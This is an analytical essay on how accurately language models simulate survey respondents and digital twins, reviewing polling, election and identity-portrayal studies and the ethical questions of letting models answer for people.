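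Simulated respondents also predict answers more accurately when opinion is polarised by party. If 90% of Democrats disapprove of a president and 90% of Republicans approve, a persona prompt that includes the person's party is nearly enough to predict the answer. The pollster then only needs the right proportion of Democrats and Republicans, which comes from a survey of real people. Opinions on zoning are harder to predict because party is a poor guide, few published polls exist, and many people form a view only when asked.

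Unfortunately, pollsters have the most reason to simulate respondents when the questions are unfamiliar. A company rarely needs to pay for an estimate of the president's approval rating, but it might pay to learn how people would react to a product or policy that nobody has polled about.

Researchers at Pew Research Center built digital twins from profile information and tested whether the twins' answers could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This result is less favourable than ChatGPT's close match in the study by Bisbee and colleagues. Pew's twins were also based on more than a short list of traits, so richer profiles do not guarantee an accurate average.

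### The spread of answers

Bisbee and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's answers varied less than those of real respondents, even where the averages agreed. A pollster who reported only the average would miss this problem, but it undermines most of what social scientists do with surveys. They often use regression to estimate how an answer changes with age or income when other traits stay the same. Bisbee's team often got significantly different estimates from simulated data than from real data.

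Language models are particularly bad at simulating people who would answer "don't know." About 3% of the people in Verasight's first test gave that answer, but the models almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The real share would be much higher for an obscure policy, so a simulated poll could report public opinion on a subject most people have no opinion about. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports a related fault in Pew's simulated respondents, which made some answers look nearly universal. Similarly, the post-trained OpenAI model gave answers approving of Joe Biden 99% of the time.

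Researchers at Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for surveys, looked for the cause by varying how much information the model had about each person. They surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters and also had an AI system interview them. They then simulated the same people, first from demographic traits alone and later with the interview transcripts added. As a baseline, they asked the model how the public's answers would be distributed, without simulating anybody.

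Simulating 996 people from their demographic traits roughly tripled the error in the spread of answers compared with making a single guess about the whole public, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, said this happened because the personas gave stereotyped answers, with each group giving its most typical reply. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the result was still worse than the single guess.

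Asking for the probability of each option for each persona, instead of one forced answer, helped more than the extra information and reduced the error by 35% to 48%. This is consistent with the example of the two groups. A simulated tenant who must choose one option will always choose "support", which hides the disagreement among tenants that an answer of "60% support, 40% oppose" would preserve. Weighting the answers to match the population could not remove the rest of the error, and no method came as close to the original survey as a second sample of people did.

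Gordon also reported that the method that was worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one. A company that only wants to know which of three slogans would be most popular could therefore get the right slogan from a simulation that is badly wrong about how many people like it.

A simulation's results can also change when public opinion has not. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt's wording altered the spread of ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Companies update and replace their models, so a pollster who tracks opinion with a commercial model can mistake an update for a change in public opinion.

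More recent work suggests that simulations can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues repeated one survey about plant-based meat alternatives over three weeks. They generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three samples of real people, for a total of 11,648 observations. The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results but not as good at reproducing those of real people, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on the blog of the research centre that published the paper (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). A client who gets the same result from two runs of a simulation has therefore learned very little about whether it is right.

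### Differences between groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares group differences among real people with those among simulated respondents. The study used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. It tested two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models. For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political outlook explained, first in the real answers and then in the simulated ones.

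The calculation is simple for the town with two groups of equal size. If p₁ and p₂ are the groups' support rates and p is their average, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² / (p(1 − p))

Among the real residents, housing status explains 0.1² / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance in views on the cap. Knowing whether people rent or own does little to predict their view, because most of the disagreement is within the two groups. In the simulation, housing status explains 0.25² / 0.25, or 25%. The simulated gap between the groups is two and a half times as large as the real one, which makes housing status appear more than six times as important as it is.

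The models that Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested made much larger errors than this. Political outlook explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. The models exaggerated the importance of people's traits for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger, more capable models did so at least as much as the smallest.

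The team then used the models to simulate a common business decision, which group of customers to target. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. They would have sent a company to the wrong group in half of the American cases and up to 72% of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, they produced a division that did not exist among real people.

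*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models predicted specific groups' answers less accurately than a pollster would by assigning every group the survey's overall average. This can happen even when a model correctly predicts which group is more supportive. In the imaginary town, the simulation does so but is wrong by 15 points for each group, while assigning 50% support to both tenants and homeowners is wrong by 10.

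Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These errors are a moral problem as well as a statistical one, because the people a simulation misrepresents most are often those with the least chance to correct it. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a second model is not a reliable check on the first.

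Other studies found similar failures. In Verasight's first test, the average error for demographic groups was about 8 points by the report's count, and the error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. In the company's later test of digital twins, the errors for party groups were 10 to 14 points, compared with 6.6 overall. The most extreme subgroup figures are uncertain, though, because the surveys of real people are imprecise too. A group that makes up 2% of a sample of 1,500 contains only 30 people, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points. Part of a 30-point error for such a group may therefore come from the survey of real people.

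The studies disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that models exaggerated them almost everywhere, and so did Pew's researchers. In Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections, the simulated voters got the direction of most divides right but understated their size. Ratto's results suggest that both can happen, depending on the topic. For example, the models erased differences in people's reports of using services and other lived experience, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race.

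One possible explanation is that models reproduce what people write about groups. Commentators write far more about how Democrats and Republicans differ than about how long poor and rich people wait to see a doctor. A model trained on such text would overstate the well-known differences and miss those that people experience but rarely write about. The method may also matter, since Verasight asked for the probability of each vote, whereas forced answers push personas towards stereotypes. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested both kinds of prompt, so the form of the answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

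A pollster can't correct the simulated gaps between groups by shrinking them all by the same amount. On some questions the gaps are already too small, and Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most.

### One person's answer

The best-known result in favour of digital twins comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans, gave a model the transcript of each interview, and had it answer the General Social Survey as that person. The twins reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

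This does not mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. People change their minds, misread questions and pick between "agree" and "strongly agree" almost at random, so nobody can expect a twin to match a person more often than the person does. Park and colleagues therefore divided one rate by the other:

relative accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats

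*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports both raw and relative accuracy for another project, Twin-2K-500, which built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins gave the right answer 72% of the time. Their relative accuracy was 88%, so people must have repeated their own answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88).

The ratio fairly allows for human inconsistency, but it makes weak predictions look good because even blind guessing scores well above zero. Suppose 60% of people give the most common answer to a question, and people repeat their own answers 82% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the individual, gives a relative accuracy of 73%. A twin that scores 85% closes less than half the gap between that guess and a perfect score. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that twins built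 only from demographic traits scored about 71%. The interviews therefore improved accuracy, but by far less than the 85% score suggests.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng focused on comparing language models with other ways of predicting people's answers. The simplest was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the American questions, the best models only matched the table and did worse than a standard statistical model trained on the same human data. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap.

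This result applies to simulations based on traits such as age, sex and region, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng leave open whether richer personas would do better. The table also requires human answers to the same question, which leaves little to simulate, whereas a language model has the advantage that it can produce answers to questions nobody has ever asked. But where human answers exist, the test shows that the model adds no information about the individual beyond what the traits already provide.

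*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested how well a language model could predict a person's answers to new questions when given their earlier answers to hundreds of others. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the average correlation between a person's answer and that of their simulated "twin" was only about 0.2, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model given no information about the person.

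The low correlation is compatible with a relative accuracy of 88%. A twin that always predicts the typical answer will often be right, because many people give typical answers. Correlation is high only when twins predict who departs from the average and in which direction, which is what digital twins are meant to do.

The paper describes five distortions. Twins rely too heavily on a person's demographic traits (*stereotyping*) and are too much alike (*insufficient individuation*). They imitate some kinds of people better than others (*representation bias*) and lean towards certain political views (*ideological bias*). They also reason better and know more than the people they represent (*hyper-rationality*). This last distortion is easy to overlook because a twin that answers a quiz correctly seems to work well, even if it has failed to predict the real person's wrong answers.

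In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, adding details about respondents could make the simulated answers less accurate, whereas adding interviews made Park's more accurate. This may be because an interview lets people explain in their own words what matters to them, while a longer list of traits gives a model more stereotypes to apply. In Verasight's first test, the model also misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters, although his overall approval rating is one of the easiest totals to simulate. The total can still be accurate if the model misclassifies a similar number of his supporters as disapproving.

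### The results of experiments

Social scientists also want to know how people's answers change when they read a different message. A model's general lean may not matter much in such an experiment. If a simulation makes everyone five points too favourable to rent caps, whether or not they read the message, the difference between those who read it and those who don't can still be right.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments that other researchers had run on representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 effects, and the correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85. The correlation was no lower for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy can't simply come from results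 in that data.

This is the strongest evidence that simulation can tell researchers something new. But a high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size, and GPT-4's were generally too large. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but a campaign that relied on those predictions would pick the right message and move opinion only half as much as it expected.

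In *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) reran 156 published experiments with three language models as respondents. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, such as a finding that people trust an apologetic company more, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Where the original researchers had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases.

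Most such results are probably false positives, although some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. Simulated answers vary less than real ones, which helps explain the false positives. If a message moves the average answer by 5 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations among real people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.5 among simulated people, whose answers have a standard deviation of only 10. With 200 people in each group, the usual test statistic is the effect in standard deviations multiplied by √(200 / 2), which is 10. This gives 2.0 for the real people, which is barely significant, and 5.0 for the simulated ones, which is highly significant.

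A model's answers may also shift toward what the prompt suggests the experimenter hopes to find. Psychologists have long worried about this with human participants, and a model's training data includes thousands of papers in which a scenario like the one in the prompt led to a significant result. Simulation is therefore better for choosing which of twenty messages to test on people than for finding out whether any of them works.

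### Elections that had not yet happened

An election held after a model's training is a good test of simulated respondents, because the model can't have read the result and researchers can check its predictions against the official count. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, Verasight froze its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. To make them, it created 1,000 simulated voters per state from a description of the electorate adjusted to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party loyalty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how each would vote.

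Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. It measures the error in the *margin*, the difference between the two parties' shares, so a miss of 8 points means an error of about 4 points in each party's share. The typical miss is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight.

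| | Typical miss, in points | Average lean towards Republicans, in points | Winners named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 | 5.7 | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 | 3.8 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did better on every measure, but the gap was not enormous. The square of the typical miss is the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining scatter between races. Without the lean, the simulation would have missed by about 6.0 points and the polls by about 5.1. About two-thirds of the simulation's disadvantage in squared error came from its larger average lean towards the Republicans. With only fourteen races, the polls' one extra correct winner could easily be luck.

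The simulation also relied on data from real people, because Verasight had built in the last election's result and a current survey of party loyalty. Its errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party loyalty and past results are least useful for predicting how these groups vote, and GPT-3's predictions were also weak for independents. A campaign looking for persuadable voters would therefore get the least reliable answers about them.

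In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford tried to improve such forecasts by making simulated voters think more like people answering a survey. They gave the simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through whether to vote and for whom. The extra detail correctly moved the estimates for the 2026 House elections towards the Democrats, but much too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

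The simulation's true error was probably smaller than ten points, because that figure compares it with the polls rather than the election result. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that pre-election polls got the direction of the 2026 election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. If the House polls were off by the same 3.8 points as the Senate polls in Verasight's comparison, the Democrats' real lead was about 12.5 points and the simulation was about six points too high.

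Verasight's simulated voters were too Republican, while those built by Jonaitis and colleagues in Amsterdam were too Democratic in the same election season, probably because the teams built their voters differently. Verasight tied its electorate to 2024, a better year for Republicans. Jonaitis and colleagues found signs that simulated voters who received news leaned further towards the Democrats, although the uncertainty was large. Pollsters therefore cannot apply one standard correction for "AI bias" to every simulated poll, and measuring a particular simulation's error requires answers from real people.

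### Who benefits from the accuracy claims

Many of these figures come from companies with a financial interest in the results. Verasight and Prolific would lose business if simulations worked well enough to replace the real people they survey. Other companies, such as StatSocial, sell the simulations. StatSocial reports in its guide *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that its digital twins are off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5 to 6 points for traditional opt-in panels.

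StatSocial's figure is compatible with the large errors that Verasight and others found, because it measures accuracy in aggregate, which is the easiest of the four targets. It does not measure accuracy about differences between groups or about individuals. The company checked its twins against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which may have been in a language model's training data. The comparison with opt-in panels is fair only if the panels answered the same questions.

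Another favourable result comes from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy new personal-care products. Simulated shoppers reached about 90% of human survey reliability, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). This score is again relative to human consistency, and Popular AI points out that the surveys asked about hypothetical purchases, so the figure doesn't mean that the simulation predicts sales with 90% accuracy. People often say they would buy something and then don't, and a simulation that copied their survey answers perfectly would repeat that error.

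Companies that sell human panels also make choices that can favour their side. They decide which models to test, how much effort to put into the prompts and which questions to ask. A question about zoning will make any simulation look worse than a question about Trump. But Verasight published results that help its competitors, including the two-point error on Trump's approval, and Prolific's researchers recommended simulation for exploratory work, objecting only to its use as a substitute for measurement.

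Pew is a nonprofit that does not compete for market-research contracts, but its reputation depends on interviewing the public. University researchers, including Ratto, the Amsterdam team and Chen, Zhu and Zheng, have less at stake in either business, and they reached similar conclusions. A reader could therefore disregard every result from companies that sell human panels and still have a case against relying on simulated groups and individuals.

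## What is wrong with letting a model answer for people?

If a city used simulated people to decide on a rent cap, a resident could complain that the simulation got her views wrong. She could also complain that nobody asked her, even if the simulation had predicted her answer exactly. Critics of simulated respondents often make both complaints together, but a better model could fix only the first.

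### How models get groups wrong

Most tests of simulated respondents compare percentages, which can't show how a simulated person explains a view. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses answers in words instead. The study covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 human participants. In July and August 2023, the researchers also told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to answer from the perspective of each identity, such as a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question.

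The nine questions covered topics such as what it is like to belong to the group, opinions on immigration and gun laws, and whether a message is offensive. The researchers then measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on the words, the meaning, or a five-point rating such as how hard the answer made life sound. With four models, that gives 24 comparisons per question.

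*Misportrayal* here means giving as a group's own view what outsiders think that group believes. The three identities with the most consistent results were these:

| Persona | "What is it like to be…?": comparisons closer to outsiders | Two political questions: comparisons closer to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
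| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The table counts only statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference in 24 comparisons. On politics, the models also misportrayed women and members of Generation Z in just over half of the comparisons. They didn't do so when judging offensive messages, where a person's identity made little difference to the answer.

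When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". This is a sighted person's idea of how blindness must affect someone's politics. Blind people form views on immigration much as everyone else does, from the news, their work and their neighbours.

The evidence for misportrayal has two weaknesses. First, in many cases the members' answers and the outsiders' imitations did not differ significantly, so it may matter little that the models' answers were closer to the imitations. Second, some participants seem to have used a language model themselves. One researcher read eight sets of answers and judged that a model had written 8 of the 100 answers by outsiders posing as women, but none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 for outsiders and 2 for members.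 A few machine-written answers among the outsiders' would make the models look closer to outsiders, especially on measures that search for the single most similar human answer.

The evidence for *flattening* is stronger. On almost every measure, for every model and nearly every identity, the simulated answers varied less than those of real group members. When the researchers sorted 100 answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Models playing a non-binary person often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants described more complicated lives, and one used both "he" and "they". Newer models still have the problem. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions. Personas that differed in several ways gave much the same answers.

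Wang and colleagues also worry that models *essentialise* identities, meaning that they treat an identity as something fixed that determines what a person is like. GPT-4 opened its replies as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey", and as a White man with "Hey buddy". The models' answers differed more from one identity to another than even the outsiders' imitations did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng similarly found that models treat traits as far more decisive than they are. Models can also stereotype in the other direction, from personality to identity. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when researchers told models to create people with extreme psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression, several models produced a disproportionate number of LGBTQ+ and non-binary people.

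### Where the errors come from

Models learn from text that rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman's restaurant review seldom mentions that she is blind, so the model can't connect it with blind people. When a text does mention blindness, the writer may well be sighted.

A hypothetical example shows how easily outsiders can write most of the texts that mention a group. Suppose members of the group write 1% of all texts and mention their identity in 10% of them, while everyone else mentions the group in 0.5% of theirs. Members' mentions then make up 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.10% of all texts, and outsiders' mentions make up 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.50%. Outsiders therefore write about five out of every six texts that mention the group, even though they rarely mention it. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders can also write most of the texts that mention White people, for a different reason. White people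 seldom mention being White because they see it as the norm.

They attribute flattening to the way developers train models to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely output and discourages variety. That explanation is incomplete. For each word, the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts complain about pronouns and 40% discuss something else, and the model gives the complaint a probability of q. Treating the choice of topic as a single step, the average penalty is

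−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. If the model puts 90% on the complaint, the penalty rises to 0.98. A model that does well in this training should therefore reproduce the mixture in its text, not just the most common theme.

The lost variety probably comes from two other sources. Articles about a small group tend to return to the same few themes, so the text is less varied than the group. Post-training then pushes a model towards one well-rated answer, which Wang and colleagues name as a likely reason OpenAI's models were especially flat. All four of their models had been trained to follow instructions, so their study can't show how much each cause contributes. If post-training is the main cause, developers could reduce flattening by training models differently. Misportrayal would be harder to fix, because the text never included the missing information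 about its authors.

### Why the same error does more harm to some groups

White people had the most lopsided result in the table, yet Wang and colleagues worry more about blind and non-binary people. The views of White Americans are easy to find in newspapers, surveys and legislatures, so a bad imitation of them will do little damage. But a company designing a website for blind customers may have no blind employees to notice that its simulated customers' answers are wrong.

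Some groups have also long had others speak for them. Parents and carers have often asked for medical treatment on behalf of autistic people, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Designers have tested products on sighted people in blindfolds, who don't use them as blind people do. These substitutes often meant well, but their mistakes lasted because the people in charge believed they had already heard from the group.

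Simulations can also flatten the differences within a group. A researcher who asks a model to answer "as a woman" may get answers that resemble those of the most written-about women and miss what is different about the lives of Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this criticism of American discrimination law long before language models existed, under the name *intersectionality*. The omission is hard to notice in a simulation because all the simulated answers share it.

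### Which remedies help

When Wang and colleagues asked for an answer from a name, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of a label, such as "a Black man", most of the models came closer to what Black participants said, perhaps because texts often appear with their authors' names. The change helped less for White people, and with Llama 2 it did not reliably help for Black men. It also does not help the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently in both kinds of question, because a name rarely reveals that someone is blind or non-binary.

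Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, did not fix flattening. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out that collecting more answers doesn't help either, because they all come from a single system.

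Leaving identity out of the prompt works well when the goal is only to collect a wide range of ideas. The researchers compared demographic personas with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short invented biographies. For every model, at least one prompt that did not mention race, gender, age or disability produced as wide a range of answers as any prompt that did, or a wider one. A designer who wants varied reactions to a new app can therefore get them without asking the model to answer as, for example, a Black woman.

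Wang and colleagues conclude that these techniques reduce the harm but do not remove it, and that the acceptable uses depend on the question. They are most critical of asking a model what it is like to be a woman, because the authority to answer that question comes from being one. They are less critical of using a model to label offensive messages, where their results showed little misportrayal. They leave open whether a developer could do better by training on text linked to its authors' identities, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng make no claim about models trained specifically to simulate respondents. A critic who objects only to these errors should be ready to drop the objection if such a model turns out to be accurate.

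### Suppose the simulator were never wrong

Suppose a city has a machine that predicts without error how any resident would answer any question. The council wants to know what residents think of a rent cap, and the machine predicts that 58% would support it. A real consultation would take two months, cost a lot of money and give the same result. Does the council have any reason to hold one?

The machine reproduces every resident's hesitations and odd reasons, so nobody can now complain that it misportrays or flattens them. But the council still has to decide which answer to use. Perhaps 58% would support the cap if someone phoned them tonight, 49% would after a month of public debate, and 63% would if the tenants' union could afford leaflets. All three predictions are correct, but they don't settle which result is the will of the city. People who organise real consultations also make this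 choice when they set the timing and wording, but residents can see what they chose and object to it. With the machine, officials can look at all the results in private and then choose which question to say they asked.

A consultation also changes the people who take part. Some residents look up what happened to rents elsewhere, argue with a neighbour or discover that others on their street have the same landlord. The model can predict all of this, but it doesn't make any of it happen. With a simulated consultation, the city would get only the number, without the better-informed residents and perhaps the new tenants' group that two months of real consultation would produce.

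### Participation as a share of power

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues think this sort of loss is inherent in replacing participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024) reviews 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested such replacement. Speed came up in 14 of the 16, cost and more diverse data in eight each, and protecting people from harm in six. They accept that these are real needs. They consider some obstacles practical, such as models' ignorance of recent events, but they also see a conflict with the values of research that better models would not resolve.

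Their main argument starts from the claim that participation should not only supply data but also bring people's interests into the work and give them some power over it. They take this idea from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation in planning. Participants have that power because they can withhold information, drop out, complain and resist. A simulated participant can't do any of this on a real person's behalf. Replacing real people with simulated ones therefore shifts that power to the researchers, however good the data are.

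The argument that replacing people with a model takes away their power is much stronger for a citizens' panel or a design workshop, where participants can change what is under discussion, than for a market research poll. Survey respondents have little power to lose, since they answer questions somebody else wrote and never hear what came of their answers. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much so-called participation is this shallow. Even so, respondents have a little leverage, because if half of them skip a question or write that it makes no sense, the pollster has a problem to deal with.

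Agnew and colleagues also argue that replacing participants with models undermines understanding. Researchers interpret a participant's answer by imagining themselves in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues describe an alien who wanders into a laboratory at night and nudges the mouse, so that the computer records a "two" on a seven-point scale comparing two designs. The researcher can't conclude that the alien prefers the first design, because nobody knows whether the alien has preferences or what the nudge meant. A language model's "two" is similarly hard to interpret, although the model has at least learned from human writing.

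This argument is convincing for today's models, but it fails in the thought experiment. If the city's machine predicts that a resident would say "two", the council can interpret that answer by imagining being the resident, just as it could if the resident had given it. The argument about understanding is about whether a simulation is valid, whereas the argument about power would apply even to a perfect simulation.

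### Who authorised the model?

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still shapes the debate, defined representing people as making them "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out four senses that she distinguished. A representative may resemble people, symbolise them or act in their interest. Or the representative may have a formal position, which depends on *authorisation*, the process that gives someone the role, and *accountability*, the means by which people can punish or remove them. A perfect simulation resembles the residents as closely as anything could. Yet they neither gave it a role nor have any way to dismiss it. That suggests an argument:

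1. Someone who speaks for others in a public decision acts as their representative.
2. A legitimate representative needs the authority of the people represented, and they must be able to withdraw it.
3. The residents have not authorised the simulation and can't withdraw it.
4. The simulation is therefore not their legitimate representative, even if it predicts their words exactly.

Defenders of simulation can reject the first step by saying that their model doesn't speak for anybody. The philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes acting for someone, as a member of parliament does, from portraying someone, as a picture does. On this view, a simulated poll only portrays public opinion and needs no mandate from voters, just as a statistician needs none to estimate how many of them own a car.

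But whether a simulation is only a picture of a group or also its spokesperson depends partly on how its audience treats it. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* describes how people become informal representatives without an election, when an audience treats their words as the group's words, relies on them to learn what the group wants, or invites them to stand in for it. Some never intended this, and some don't know it has happened. A council that files a simulation's report on tenants among its background papers is using it as a picture. If the council announces "tenants told us", or gives the simulation the tenants' place at a hearing, it has made the simulation their spokesperson. A simulation will not protest against being given this role unless someone has built it to. People can, though Townsend and Lupin point out that audiences sometimes ignore their protests.

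The second step can also be challenged. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes legislators who feel responsible for people in other districts, who can't vote for them or remove them. A senator who speaks up for another state's prisoners seems to do nothing illegitimate. Mansbridge also stresses an older meaning of accountability, in which representatives explain what they did and why. A model can produce a tenant's reasons, but only the councillors can answer for the decision to consult it instead of the tenant, and voters can remove them. So an honest council may tell people that it predicted most of them would agree and then made the decision itself, but not that they agreed.

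In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin interprets the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke as thinking that interests are objective and "unattached" to particular people, so a wise legislator could discover and serve them without asking anyone. A council that consults a model treats opinions in much the same way, as facts it can look up without involving the people who hold them. Pitkin herself thinks representatives may use their own judgement, but must treat the people they represent as "capable of action and judgment" too, and those people's wishes must be able to affect what their representatives do.

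Residents could also authorise a model themselves. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects in which models predict individuals' preferences in order to stand in for them. In one project, participants wrote about abortion policy, then GPT-4 helped to draft new statements and predicted who would support them. 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". These participants had supplied the material and could check the result. Such a proxy would meet most of Pitkin's formal conditions if a resident chose it, saw its answers before they counted and could overrule or dismiss it.

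Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of the process are valuable in themselves, not only for their results, and that automating those parts destroys that value. They are more hopeful about models that help citizens find information and hold leaders to account. Their position can seem too strict towards a busy person who freely chooses a model as a proxy for minor questions, since people already let parties and unions speak for them. But those organisations have members who meet, argue and replace their leaders.

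### Speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for others, particularly people less privileged than oneself. She does not accept a general rule that people should speak only for themselves, because someone who stays silent may abandon people who need an advocate. She proposes that anyone who wants to speak for others examine why they want to, how their own position affects what they say, whether they will be accountable for it, and what effect their words are likely to have.

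The council can apply these tests to its perfect machine. The council wants to speak for tenants because that is quicker than listening to them, which is not a good reason when the tenants live ten minutes away. The machine has no social position to distort its answers, but the councillors who choose the questions may be landlords. Nobody outside the council can check the answers, so it is unclear who would admit to a mistake. Officials would probably also get used to learning about tenants without talking to them.

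An aid agency would do better on these tests if it used a simulation to argue for refugees whom a government won't let anyone interview. Its reason for speaking is better, it can put its own name to the claims, and otherwise nobody would mention the refugees at all. Under Alcoff's approach, then, simulation isn't always wrong, but it is wrong to use it to avoid people who are available and willing to speak.

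### Is a stated opinion only a fact?

Suppose a surgeon knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation. If the patient is awake, the surgeon must still ask, because predicting that she will agree doesn't mean she has agreed. If she is unconscious and will die without the operation, the surgeon may act on the prediction, since nobody can ask her.

Stating an opinion can be an act in the same way. A tenant who tells the council that she supports the cap takes a side. She can add conditions, change her mind when she hears herself say it, or refuse to answer. If the council's decision is supposed to rest on what residents have said, a correct prediction of what they would have said can't replace their answers, just as the surgeon's certainty can't replace the patient's consent.

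Even if a model could name the same winner as a city election at no cost, most people would object if the city cancelled the vote. This suggests that they value voting for more than the information it collects. A defender of using models can reply that votes, unlike anonymous poll answers, are binding. That distinction is fair, and it means the argument against replacing people weakens as the stakes fall. The argument is strongest for votes and consent, strong for consultations that the law requires before a decision, and weak for a company choosing between two slogans.

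Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center says that opinion polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people are facing. But a poll is also a measurement, and governments don't need respondents' permission to act on it. Still, respondents choose to tell someone what they think, a small act that is missing when a model predicts their answers.

A perfect simulator would do the most damage to people's ability to withhold an opinion. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi counts silence as one way that people and their representatives make a point. A tenant might refuse to answer because she distrusts the council or thinks the consultation is a sham. The simulator can correctly predict that she would refuse, but it can also predict what she would have said if she had trusted the council and the consultation. Once officials can look up that answer, her refusal no longer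 keeps her opinion from them, and she loses a form of protest without ever learning that they consulted a simulation of her. Whether anyone may simulate her without her consent is a separate question.

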